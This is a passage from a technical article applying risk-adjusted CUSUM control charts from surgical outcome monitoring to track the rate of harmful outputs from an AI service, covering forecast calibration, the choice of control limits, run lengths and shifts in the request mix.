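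OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show how large such errors can be. Production rates were more than 1.44 times the forecast in six of the 11 categories of disallowed content: harassment, emotional reliance, mental health, sexual content involving minors, extremism, and hate. If an operator had used those forecasts as expected counts, the charts for all six would have climbed from the first day. Harassment had a forecast of 36.5 per 100,000 responses and an observed rate of 63.4, so its chart total would have risen by about 7.4 per 100,000 graded turns and passed a limit of 4.5 after about 60,000 turns.

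Chance accounts for some of this. Of the six, only emotional reliance has a 95% interval that lies entirely above 1.44. The forecasts were also harder to get right than those of a risk model fitted to the same system's past traffic, because they predicted a new model's behaviour from the old model's conversations. The self-harm forecast was too high, at 5.5 against an observed rate of 3.7. With an over-prediction of 49%, a doubling of the rate would not push the total up, although chance could explain this error too.

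Steiner and colleagues ran a second chart to detect improvement, with R = 0.5, and recommend re-estimating the risks if it signals. This chart is also useful for checking the risk model. For tiny risks, its total moves towards a signal when O/E falls below 0.72, which happens when the model overestimates risk by more than 39%. The same error would stop a chart for R = 2 from climbing after the risk doubled. If the system has been stable since the reference period, a signal on the second chart probably means that the predictions are too high.

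The second chart, for improvement, doesn't help if the deterioration has already begun. If predictions are 39% too high and harm has doubled, O/E is 1.44, so the chart doesn't signal. The operator has to check calibration while the system is known to be working normally, ideally by running a saved copy of the reference system on new requests.

### Setting the control limit

A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. To choose a limit, the operator needs the average run length for each candidate. Steiner and colleagues calculate it with a Markov chain, a model in which the chart's next position depends only on its current position.

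They divide the range from zero to h into small steps. For each step, they use the mix of patient risks to find the probability that the next patient moves the total to each other step. If A is the table of these probabilities for steps below the limit, and L lists the average run length from each starting step, then

L = 1 + A × L

because the chart always uses one more patient and then continues from wherever the total lands. Solving these equations gives the run length from a start at zero.

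In their example, they multiply all scores by 60 and round to whole numbers, so the limit of 4.5 becomes 270. The total rises 40 steps when a patient with a Parsonnet score of zero dies and falls one step when such a patient survives. These patients make up 22% of the trainees' cases and have a 2.5% risk of dying, so the next case has a 0.55% chance of moving the total up 40 steps. Wittenberg attributes the inaccurate figure of 9,600 mainly to this coarse grid and simple rounding, and uses up to 80,000 steps instead of about 250.

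The grid would not work for AI requests, because an ordinary request's score of −0.00002, multiplied by 60, rounds to zero. Harmless responses to ordinary requests would therefore never lower the total. A grid fine enough to represent that score would need 225,000 steps.

Simulation is simpler. If the predictions are right and harms are independent, the expected count that builds up between one harm and the next varies randomly, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. To simulate a chart, the operator:

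1. draws a gap from that distribution and subtracts (R − 1) times the gap from the total, stopping at zero
2. adds ln R for the harm
3. repeats until the total reaches h, then adds up the gaps

The average over many runs is the run length in expected harms. To find how quickly the chart detects a doubling, the operator halves the gaps. For R = 2, a direct calculation for this model gives the following results, with time based on 40 expected harms a week, or about a million graded turns:

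| h | Expected harms between false alarms | Time between false alarms | Expected harms to detect a doubling | Time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 350 | 9 weeks | 10 | 2 days |
| 6 | 1,600 | 9 months | 14 | 2 days |
| 8 | 12,200 | 6 years | 19 | 3 days |
| 11 | 246,000 | 118 years | 27 | 5 days |

The same calculation agrees with a published surgical example, in which Steiner and Woodall used a limit of 1.7 for patients with a 1% risk of death and got a false alarm about every 1,300 patients. Both give 13 expected deaths per false alarm.

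A limit of 4.5 suited the surgical centre, where 7,388 patients amounted to more than seven years of operations. An AI service using the same limit would have a false alarm every nine weeks. The interval between false alarms grows exponentially with the limit, h, while the detection time grows only linearly. Raising the limit from 4.5 to 8 makes false alarms about 35 times rarer and adds less than two days to the detection of a doubling. A limit of around 8 seems a sensible starting point for a service of this size.

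An average run length can overstate how long a chart typically runs before a false alarm. Gombay and colleagues found a mean of 6,967 patients between false alarms but a median of 4,824. When the simulated deterioration began at patient 9,000, 70% of the charts had already given a false alarm.

They propose four alternative tests that keep the chance of any false alarm near 5% over 9,600 patients. For a doubling that started at patient 3,000, the fastest test took about 950 more patients to signal, compared with 183 for CUSUM charts that hadn't already given a false alarm. These delays aren't directly comparable, because the CUSUM had about a 75% chance of a false alarm over the same period. Setting the CUSUM's limit to about 8 would reduce that chance to 5%, and by the low-risk approximation it would then detect the doubling after roughly 300 patients. In surgery the delay is probably somewhat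 longer, but still well below 950 patients.

*CGR-CUSUM* (2022) monitors hospitals with a chart that estimates the size of the deterioration instead of fixing R in advance. It sets limits by simulation so that the chance of a false alarm over six years is 5%. Staff who respond to alarms may find that easier to interpret than an average run length. For the R = 2 chart with 40 expected harms a week, a limit of about 11 gives the same false-alarm probability over six years. Estimating the deterioration causes problems when events are rare. *CGR-CUSUM* caps the estimate at six times the normal rate because, without a cap, a single patient whose implant failed within a day or two of surgery almost always triggered an alarm.

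All these limits assume that harms are independent. Seven harmful outputs in quick succession add 4.85 to the chart, so one persistent user can push it from zero past a limit of 4.5 unless the operator counts only each user's first harm of the week.

### When the mix changes

Risk adjustment corrects the expected count when users send riskier requests, but it doesn't keep the false alarm rate constant. Wittenberg calculated run lengths for more than 100,000 different mixes of surgical risk, all with accurate predictions and no change in performance. A limit that gave one false alarm per 7,500 patients in the original mix gave one per 4,342 in an artificial high-risk mix and one per 12,434 in an artificial low-risk mix. The average risk score affected the false alarm rate much more than the shape of the distribution did.

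Real changes in the mix of patients had a smaller effect, changing the run length at the UK centre by no more than about 10% in any year from 1994 to 1998. Run lengths varied more between surgeons, from 6,063 to 10,759 patients, so a single limit would give some surgeons nearly twice as many false alarms per patient as others.

Wittenberg also shows one simulated chart that gives a false alarm about 150 patients after a switch to the high-risk mix, and another that fails to detect a doubling of the odds after a switch to the low-risk mix. These are single runs chosen to illustrate the danger. With a run length of 4,342, a false alarm within 150 patients should happen at most about 3% of the time.

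Most of the effect comes from counting time in patients. By the centre's risk formula, the high-risk mix has about twice as many expected deaths per patient as the original mix, so the chart moves more over the same number of operations. This explains nearly all of the effect for AI requests, because when every p is tiny, the total depends only on O and E. A given limit then produces the same number of false alarms per expected harm whatever the mix.

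If the risky share of the two-group traffic doubles from 1% to 2%, E rises from 39.8 to 59.6 per million turns. A chart with a limit of h = 8 and a million graded turns a week then has a false alarm about every four years instead of every six. The operator can accept this, since the chart also detects a doubling sooner, or restore the old interval by raising h by ln(59.6/39.8), about 0.4.

Wittenberg recommends *dynamic probability control limits*, which make this adjustment automatically. Zhang and Woodall introduced them for risk-adjusted charts in 2015. The operator simulates thousands of charts for an unchanged system, using the predicted risks of the cases that arrived. At each step, the operator sets the limit so that a tiny, fixed fraction of the simulated charts exceeds it, then removes those charts and continues with the rest. So the limit rises when riskier cases arrive and falls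 when they become rarer, and the operator doesn't have to predict the future mix of cases. An AI operator could update the limit once a day instead of after every request.

Wittenberg also suggests monitoring the mix of requests alongside the harms. This is worth doing even with adaptive limits, because the simulations used to set them assume that every p is right. For example, the earlier model that predicts only about half the true risk for risky requests has an O/E of 1.51 once those requests make up 5% of traffic, even if the system hasn't changed. That is above 1.44, so the R = 2 chart climbs towards a false alarm, and adaptive limits calculated from the same wrong predictions won't prevent it.
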